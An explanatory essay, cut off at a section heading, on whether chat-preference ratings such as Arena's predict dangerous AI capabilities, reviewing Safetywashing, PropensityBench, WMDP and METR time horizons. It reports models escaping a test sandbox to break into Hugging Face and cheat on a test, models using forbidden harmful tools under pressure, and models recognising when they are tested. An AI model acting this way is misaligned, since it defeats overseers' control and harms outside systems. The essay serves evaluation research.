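# Do gains in general helpfulness ratings predict gains in dangerous AI capabilities?

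## What the two kinds of measurement are, and what it means for one to predict the other

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two of the many ways to test them differ greatly in price and purpose. A *chat rating* is a score based on people's votes for which of two model answers they prefer. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could substantially help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research on its own.

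Several large developers have published *thresholds* for such dangers, meaning levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. To check whether a new model has crossed one, a developer runs a *full evaluation*: automated tests that try to elicit the model's best performance, attempts by experts to get harmful work from it, and trials with human participants. Doing all of this for every version of every model is impractical, so somebody has to choose a *trigger*, the condition that makes a full evaluation due. A score that was easy to obtain and rose whenever danger rose would make an excellent trigger. Whether any existing score does this is a factual question, and measuring the wrong sort of agreement between score and danger can easily give the wrong answer.

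### What each measurement costs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives typical durations for capability tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Automated benchmarks take days. A closer look at a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if early findings look bad. Simulations of a whole attack, which may need human participants, are "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model.

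Testing AI models is expensive even when it is fully automated. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, reports that one leaderboard project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to test nine models on nine benchmarks. Running one leading model once through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. A talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Time is also a constraint. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now have far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

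Chat ratings avoid nearly all of this. The best known come from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS opened in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. Visitors use the models for free, and the ratings are based on their votes. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows new models being added to at least one leaderboard every few days. Arena's *FAQ* explains that developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames, so a developer may have votes on a model before its launch.

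### How votes become a rating

On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Votes from visitors who already know the names do not count toward the ranking. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site uses comparisons instead of marks because strangers share no marking scheme, but each can pick the better of two answers.

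The votes become ratings through a formula that chess players know from the Elo system. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so visitors should prefer A about 64% of the time. With a 50-point lead, the share falls to about 57%. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

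Arena calculates ratings from the votes by finding the ratings under which those votes would have been most probable, which statisticians call fitting a Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS adopted this method in a 2023 update, also titled *Chatbot Arena*. It replaced the chess procedure, which adjusts players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That weighting suits people, who improve with practice, but a finished model does not improve between votes, so their order should not matter. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

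The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave each expected vote share unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. It also doesn't represent a fixed level of satisfaction. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Across the platform, the average model of August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023, equivalent to a gap of about 220 rating points. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the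 end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

If testers run a hacking test with fixed tasks the same way each time, a model that solves 30% of the tasks in 2026 does as well as one that solved 30% in 2024. Chat ratings from different tables may not be comparable, so anyone computing a gain should take both models' ratings from the same table. The top model in LMSYS's December 2023 update had 1,217 points and the top model on Arena's board in November 2026 had 1,527, but the 310-point difference measures a gain only if the two tables share a reference point.

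Near the top of the board the gaps are small. On 22 November 2026, first and fifteenth place were 34 points apart, so the leader would be expected to win about 55% of the votes between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on the board since February, was one point above the company's Claude Fable 5.2, which joined more than eight months later. Differences that small are hard to tell from noise, however much the two models differ in other abilities.

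Readers of the evidence often confuse chat ratings with *general capability scores*. A general capability score is a single number computed from a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, such as science questions or programming tasks with known right answers. It doesn't depend on votes, so charm and neat formatting don't raise it. Evidence that general capability scores track danger would therefore not show that chat ratings do.

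### Dangerous-capability evaluations, from cheap to dear

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests of dangerous capabilities to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, contains questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for what a malicious person might want to know. Other tests use questions about faults in virology experiments and compare the model's answers with those of specialists. Software can mark most of these tests within hours. Their weakness is that a person or a model may know the answer and still fail at the work.

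Automated agent tasks are closer to real work. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form of hacking practice, testers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a short string of text, the "flag", behind it. The model types commands at a command line, reads the output, revises its plan and tries again, and it scores if it submits the right string. Tests of autonomous AI research work similarly. The model has to write an efficient algorithm or improve a piece of machine-learning code, and software compares the result with what human experts achieved. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks.

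Expert red-teaming replaces the marking program with a specialist. A virologist or professional penetration tester plays the attacker, follows up on promising answers, drops useless ones and judges whether the result would work. The specialist can consider things an answer key doesn't cover, but the work takes time from experts who are in short supply and is hard to repeat exactly on the next model.

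An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people do a task. The organisers give one group of participants the model and another only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well the groups do. Of all the tests, this comes closest to measuring how much a model would help a real attacker, but a small trial can miss a real effect. The trial also gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

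Results from one kind of test do not always carry over to another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes help with writing a laboratory protocol from help with completing the work at the bench. Trials of the two have produced different results. The guide also argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, the danger depends on the user as well as the model. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials, so the same assistance can take it much further than it would take a novice.

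### Capability, propensity and elicitation

All of these tests measure capability, which is what a model can do. *Propensity* is how readily a model chooses a harmful action. An obedient model with real hacking skill will help a criminal who asks, while a wayward model without that skill will achieve little. CSIS describes a case that involved both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models needed capability to break in, and they showed propensity by doing so when their operators had not intended it.

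The distinction affects how testers interpret a low score. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may fail a hacking test only because it declines to try, and a determined attacker might get round the refusal. Some developers therefore keep versions with reduced safety restrictions for testing only. Chat votes seldom involve such requests. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, moderation software flagged about 3% of users' requests as unsafe.

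*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. It can change a result completely. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. In separate work with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). One of AISI's tasks, "The Last Ones", takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to the news site The Decoder. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure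 for every model.

Answers in Arena's votes up to January 2024 averaged 269 tokens. Extra computing seems to raise chat ratings only slightly. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points with its reasoning effort on high and at 1,496 without that setting. That gap corresponds to the higher-rated version winning about 51% of votes between the two.

A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do, reached with a given amount of testing effort. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Both problems make it harder to judge whether helpfulness ratings predict dangerous capabilities. If a hacking score jumps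 from one model to the next while the chat rating stays flat, part of the jump may come from greater testing effort, and the real gain that the rating failed to predict would then be smaller than it seems.

### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that chat ratings predict danger can mean at least four things, and a score may pass on one and fail on another.

The claim that one measurement predicts the other may be about *ranking* models at one time, meaning that among today's models, the ones people prefer are also better at hacking. The usual measure is a correlation. The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. It is negative if one value falls as the other rises. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it measures only how far the two orderings agree.

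*Tracking gains* means that when a new version improves a lot on its predecessor in chat, it also improves a lot at hacking. To test this, we compare the changes in the two scores from each model to its successor. A developer deciding whether a new version needs a full evaluation usually wants to know something like this.

*Forecasting* means fitting a relationship to existing models and using it to estimate an untested model's score. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that the fitted relationship accounts for. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared prediction error, and it gives the typical size of an error in the test's units. Either measure can make a forecast look more accurate than it is if the analyst computes it on the same models used to fit the relationship. The *residual* is the part of a model's test score that the general score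 does not predict.

Finally, a helpfulness rating can be used to predict whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Average error is a poor measure of this kind of prediction, because most models may be far from the threshold. It is better to count how many dangerous models the rating misses and how many harmless ones it flags for more expensive tests.

Any of these claims also has to be about a specific danger. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. CSIS holds that danger does not increase evenly across fields as models grow more intelligent. Hacking happens entirely on computers, and developers train models heavily on code because software can check it. Making a biological weapon still requires materials and physical work. The same gain in a general score could accompany a large change in one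 of these two fields and almost none in the other.

### Why levels and gains can disagree

Two of these meanings can differ greatly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose five successive models have the following chat ratings and scores out of 100 on a hacking test.

| Model | Chat rating | Gain in rating | Cyber score | Gain in cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1300 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 1340 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
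| 3 | 1350 | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 1390 | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| 5 | 1400 | 10 | 55 | 22 |

The two measures appear to agree very well on *levels*, meaning the scores themselves. The Pearson correlation is about 0.88, and a straight line through the five points has an R-squared of 0.78. The Spearman correlation is 1 because each model scores higher than its predecessor on both measures.

The gains, however, are negatively correlated, at about −0.99. The two 40-point rating gains came with cyber gains of 2 and 3, while the two 10-point rating gains came with cyber gains of 18 and 22. A developer who ordered a full evaluation only after a large rise in chat rating would have tested models 2 and 4 and skipped models 3 and 5, which had the larger cyber gains.

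Forecasts and threshold decisions are also unreliable. A line fitted to the first four models predicts a score of about 36 for the fifth, which actually scores 55. Even a line fitted to all five models, including the fifth model's actual score, puts it at about 46. If the threshold were 50, a rule based on that second line would have cleared the fifth model even though it had crossed the threshold.

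The invented numbers are extreme, and four gains would be far too few to settle anything about real models. But high correlations between levels are common in real data too, because any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. For example, Arena's vote count rose from about 130,000 in December 2023 to more than nine million in November 2026. That count will correlate strongly with the hacking scores of steadily improving models, even though collecting votes doesn't teach models to hack.

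If more computing power and better training raise both chat ratings and hacking skill, chat ratings can serve as a proxy for hacking skill as long as those causes keep raising both. The proxy fails when developers raise one without the other, whether by tuning a model to please voters or by training it hard on code. Comparing gains instead of scores is a stricter test because it removes much of the upward trend they share. However, it leaves fewer data points, and they are noisier because each gain includes the measurement error of two scores.

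## Two studies that set chat ratings beside measures of danger

A direct test would correlate the chat ratings of a group of models with their results on dangerous-capability evaluations. Two published studies come close to this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat ratings with general capability, and general capability with hazardous knowledge, but never chat ratings with hazardous knowledge. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) compared chat ratings with how often models used a harmful tool that their instructions forbade, which measures propensity rather than dangerous capability.

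### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer can raise a model's "safety" scores just by making it bigger, then advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. To get a general capability score for comparison, the researchers ran 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and questions about everyday physical common sense.

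All 26 models were open, meaning their developers had published the files for anyone to run. They included Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers left leading closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because they could not easily get the answer probabilities they needed. The results cover open models from mid-2024 and earlier, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

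To reduce twelve results to one number, Ren and colleagues used *principal component analysis*. They first put all the benchmarks on one scale by subtracting the average score from each model's score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the benchmark is easy or hard. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its twelve rescaled results:

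capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights spread the models' totals as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, doubling every weight would always spread the totals further.

With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph whose axes are the mathematics result and the medical result. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in medicine, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, and a model's capability score is its position in that direction. With twelve benchmarks the graph has twelve axes, but the calculation is the same.

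The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. This figure mostly reflects how closely the benchmarks were correlated. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.675, and if every pair had correlated at exactly that level, the first component would have captured (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%, of the variation. The score leaves out the remaining 29%, which includes cases where a model was unusually good at one thing for its general level. An unexpected dangerous skill would also look like this.

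The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and averaged zero across the group. Like chat ratings, they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the analysis. Epoch AI's capability index is a newer score of the same general kind.

Ren and colleagues then computed Spearman correlations between the capability score and two measures of what people prefer. The correlation was 0.621 for Chatbot Arena and 0.787 for MT-Bench (the paper prints these as 62.1% and 78.7%). In MT-Bench, another AI model, rather than human voters, grades the answers to 80 conversation questions in a way meant to match human preferences.

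For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Arena ratings correlated with the capability score slightly less strongly than ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another. The researchers concluded that measures of human preference largely reflect general capability and the amount of computing used in training.

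"Largely" is a strong word for the Arena correlation of 0.621. Squaring it shows that the capability ranking accounts for about 39% of the variation in the Arena ranking. The rest could be noise, or qualities that voters like but the twelve benchmarks don't measure. The estimate is also imprecise, because Ren and colleagues dropped the models that the Arena did not list, leaving fewer than 26. Even with 26 models, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

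### Hazardous knowledge tracked general capability closely

To measure dangerous abilities, Ren and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help an attacker, then wrote questions that such an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

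Because publishing dangerous questions would be a hazard, Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material and kept questions on closely related knowledge. Some cover what comes before the dangerous step, such as published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible. Others cover one component of a weapon, such as the part of a cyberweapon that triggers it.

*Safetywashing* reports negative correlations between WMDP scores and general capability because Ren and colleagues rescored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, this gave lower scores to models that answered more hazardous questions correctly. With the sign reversed, accuracy correlated with general capability at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. Among these 26 models, the generally stronger ones almost always answered more of the hazardous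 questions correctly.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a plausible reason why Arena ratings and hazardous biology knowledge rise together. Across the 21 chat models for which Ren and colleagues had compute estimates, compute correlated at 0.911 with hazardous biology knowledge and at 0.615 with Arena ratings. Larger training runs seem to have raised both, as they would raise most things a model learns from text.

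The test format probably also raised the correlations between general capability and WMDP. Most of the twelve ordinary benchmarks are multiple-choice, like WMDP, and one of them contains medical exam questions. A model that is good at picking the right option from four will score higher on both WMDP and those benchmarks. The high correlations do not show that general capability predicts how well a model can break into a network or guide someone through laboratory work.

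Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The benchmark is therefore better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones, and a strong biology score does not establish that a model would be of real help in a laboratory.

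### The correlation that nobody computed

The two results together do not show that Arena ratings correlate with hazardous knowledge. Arena ratings correlate with general capability, and general capability correlates with hazardous knowledge, but two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. For example, people's height may correlate with their weight, and their weight with their blood pressure, while height and blood pressure are barely correlated.

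Two known correlations do limit the third. If they are r₁ and r₂, and all three come from the same models, the third must lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For Arena and biology, r₁ is 0.621 and r₂ is 0.875:

- The product r₁r₂ is 0.543.
- 1 − r₁² is 0.614 and 1 − r₂² is 0.234. Multiplied together they give 0.144, whose square root is 0.379.
- The limits are 0.543 − 0.379 = 0.16 and 0.543 + 0.379 = 0.92.

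The formula comes from geometry. The models' scores on a measure, with their average subtracted, can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per model. The correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.621 corresponds to about 52 degrees and 0.875 to about 29 degrees. The arrow for general capability is 52 degrees from one of the other two arrows and 29 degrees from the other, so the angle between those two is between 23 and 81 degrees. Their correlation is therefore between 0.16 and 0.92. The same limits hold for Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations of ranks.

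| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Lowest possible correlation with Arena | Highest possible correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Computer security | 0.860 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

A chat rating would be an excellent guide to hazardous knowledge at the top of these ranges and nearly useless at the bottom. The middle is more plausible than either end, because each end requires very specific conditions. At the lower limit, for example, models that voters like for reasons other than general capability would need to have unusually little hazardous knowledge for their level of capability, though the published correlations cannot rule that out.

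These limits are only approximate. They are calculated as if every figure covered the same group of models, but the Arena figure leaves some out. They also treat 0.621 and 0.875 as exact, and sampling error in either would widen the range.

If Ren and colleagues had computed the missing correlation, it would have related levels of the two measures rather than gains. Their group mixes models of half a billion parameters with models hundreds of times larger, and almost any two abilities correlate across such a wide range. A developer deciding whether to test a new release makes a much narrower comparison, between two strong models that may differ by a few rating points. The correlation across the whole range can be high even if the ordering among the top few models is close to random.

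### PropensityBench: ratings against the choice of a forbidden tool

Sehwag and colleagues studied what models choose to do in 979 invented workplace situations. The situations cover computer security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which here includes a model copying itself, gathering resources or evading human control. In each one, the model has a job that it can finish with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do.

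Each time the model calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error and an explanation that the fault lies in the underlying system, not in its request. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, it receives up to twelve messages with increasing pressure to finish. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce resources, the prospect of more power, threats to the model's own survival, or the small chance of anyone noticing. Applying all six to 979 situations makes 5,874 tests.

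The *PropensityScore* is the percentage of tests in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point, averaged so that the four subjects count equally. Across twelve models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure, 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the answer was no in more than 99% of cases on average.

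The researchers then plotted the models' scores under pressure against their LMArena ratings and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10. They concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity, but their measure of general capability was a chat rating.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this small correlation. The plot's caption correlates ratings with PropensityScore, which would make higher-rated models slightly *more* inclined to use the harmful tool. The main text correlates ratings with safety, defined as 100 minus PropensityScore, which would make them slightly *less* inclined. The direction hardly matters here, because the uncertainty is far larger than the correlation of 0.10. The paper gives no confidence interval for the correlation, but the standard approximation for twelve models gives a 95% interval of about −0.50 to 0.64.

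The result counts against a very strong link between chat ratings and propensity, but a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Repeating the tests would help little, because Sehwag and colleagues ran them three times and the overall scores under pressure varied by only about one percentage point. Testing more models would help more. The comparison includes only twelve, and they are not fully independent, since four come from OpenAI and three from Google.

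Test conditions also matter. One harmful tool had a name that referred openly to forcing an escalation of access rights. Sehwag and colleagues also ran a version that called it something like "enable direct log access" but kept the same function and warnings. Across all the situations, innocent names raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by less than one point. The correlation of 0.10 comes from the version with alarming names.

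### Why a weak link to propensity leaves capability open

PropensityBench is designed to exclude capability from the comparison. Its forbidden tools are simulations that work immediately and need no input, so a model can use them without knowing any virology or hacking. Under pressure, Qwen 3 8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, used the forbidden tools in 75.2% of tests, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0%. These similar rates don't show that the two models are about equally good at breaking into networks. A capability test would make each model do the work itself, which could produce a quite different ranking.

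For the same reason, chat ratings could rise closely with hacking skill even if they were unrelated to propensity. Suppose better training makes models both more pleasant to talk to and better at hacking, while each company's safety training determines whether its models obey prohibitions. Ratings would then closely track hacking skill but barely track obedience to prohibitions. Someone planning an attack already has the bad intention and needs only the skill from a model, so the ratings would still be informative about that danger.

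*Safetywashing* reports a similar split within one set of models. Hazardous knowledge across all three WMDP subjects had a correlation of 0.886 with general capability. Ren and colleagues also measured how well the models resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. More capable models tended to resist less, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.28 to −0.43 depending on the type of attack.

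However, propensity sometimes rises with capability. In the same study, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them grew clearly with capability, at a correlation of 0.668, so each tendency needs to be measured separately.

### Two audits of tests for AI agents

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at how ability and choice get mixed up in safety tests of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as write answers. Neither study uses chat ratings, so they help interpret PropensityBench but don't show whether ratings are linked to danger.

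Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps and scored 684 of them in the main analysis. In one example, a user asks the agent to download a song and the app shows a payment page. Stopping to ask the user is safe, and tapping the subscription button is unsafe. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also does no harm, but only because it failed to do anything useful.

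Tang and colleagues first counted relevant actions, then calculated the share that were safe. They compared both measures with the agents' success on ordinary phone tasks.

| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks (%) | Relevant action at a risky moment (%) | Safe share of relevant actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 73.4 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 65.8 | 88.0 |
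| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 45.9 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 52.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 28.5 | 66.7 |

Ordinary success correlated at 0.906 with producing a relevant action and at only 0.239 with choosing safely. Most of that gap comes from AutoGLM 9B, by far the weakest agent. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the table are about 0.79 for relevant action and 0.71 for safe choice. The 66.7% for AutoGLM also covers only the 28.5% of moments in which it did something relevant, and those may have been easier than average. Eight agents are too few to show how strongly ability and safe choice go together.

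An experiment in the same study is more convincing because Tang and colleagues changed only one thing. They removed the screenshots that some of the agents rely on from 200 of the cases. Failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents caused less harm because they could no longer see what they were doing, but an evaluator who counted only harmful outcomes would have recorded an improvement in safety.

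Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, with 18 models in common across three of them. They also computed a capability score from two tests of academic knowledge. Across 20 models, higher scores went with more success on customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60). Across 21 models, higher scores went with less safe behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets (−0.44). But when Wang and colleagues extended those scenarios to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and there was not enough data to tell whether the change was real or due to chance.

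Their clearest warning is that correlations from small groups of models are unreliable. Across seven models, skill at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to trade off against a low score for completing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They also estimate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more. With twelve models, PropensityBench could easily have missed a correlation large enough to be useful.

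Wang and colleagues found another problem with AgentHarm, the benchmark used to score harmful task completion. It gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit for safety as one that refuses. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with the second-lowest result in the group on a test of graduate-level science. Its AgentHarm score alone does not show how often it refused and how often it was unable to do the task.

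## How closely ordinary, cyber and autonomy benchmarks move together

Ren and colleagues computed their capability score from 26 open models and twelve benchmarks, most of which are now too easy for the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the current version, and a few of them test hacking or long stretches of unsupervised work. If those skills improve along with ordinary ones, a developer could treat a rise in the index as a sign that a full evaluation is due.

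### How item response theory turns scores into one ability

Averaging benchmark results would not work, because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Models from 2023 have results on tests that are trivial for a 2026 model, and few people run them on the hardest tests of 2026. Educational testers developed *item response theory* to solve a similar problem, comparing pupils who sit different exams.

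The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with this formula, in which e is about 2.718:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with ability along an S-shaped *logistic curve*, which flattens near 0% and 100%. Arena's ratings use the same curve to compare a model with another model instead of a benchmark.

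The slope sets how quickly scores rise around the 50% mark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4. Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. For a model with an ability of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty:

- On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, e^(−0.97) is 0.38, and 1/1.38 gives an expected score of 72%.
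- On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, e^(−0.37) is 0.69, and 1/1.69 gives 59%.

A model with an ability of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A ten-point gain in ability from there would add 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. If scores on a hacking test rise steeply with ability, models could go from mostly failing it to mostly passing it between two releases while the general index rose by an unremarkable amount.

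Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. This works only if the sets of benchmarks taken by different models overlap. For example, if one group of models took an easy and a medium test, and another group took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test allows the two groups to be compared. Only differences have meaning, as with Arena ratings, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

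### Most benchmarks agree on the order of models

Epoch AI also calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of benchmarks, using 17 benchmarks on which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (In its notes on the analysis, Epoch AI swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, probably by mistake.) Hacking had no separate category, so the 0.68 does not show how well hacking tests agree with the rest.

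The index's correlations with its component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch AI does not name the benchmark at 0.46, but it warns that Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and that benchmarks may rank some models differently over so short a period. A low correlation could therefore mean that a benchmark measures an unusual skill, or only that the models it covers are close in ability.

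*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind ECI, fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and examined where its predictions fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the method predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The errors differ by company, which suggests that each company had trained harder for some skills than for others.

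### The index and METR's time horizon

The best evidence on autonomy involves the *time horizon*, a measure from the independent evaluator METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than most of ECI's other components.

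To measure task length, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, though its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

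Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R-squared of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than useless as a predictor. The fitted relationship, on the paper's original scale, is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5 had a C of 2.65, which predicts a time horizon of about 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. That is a respectable estimate from benchmarks that mostly don't involve long tasks. However, the data covered only about 26 models, and about ten of them served to check the fit.

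### Models years apart inflate the agreement

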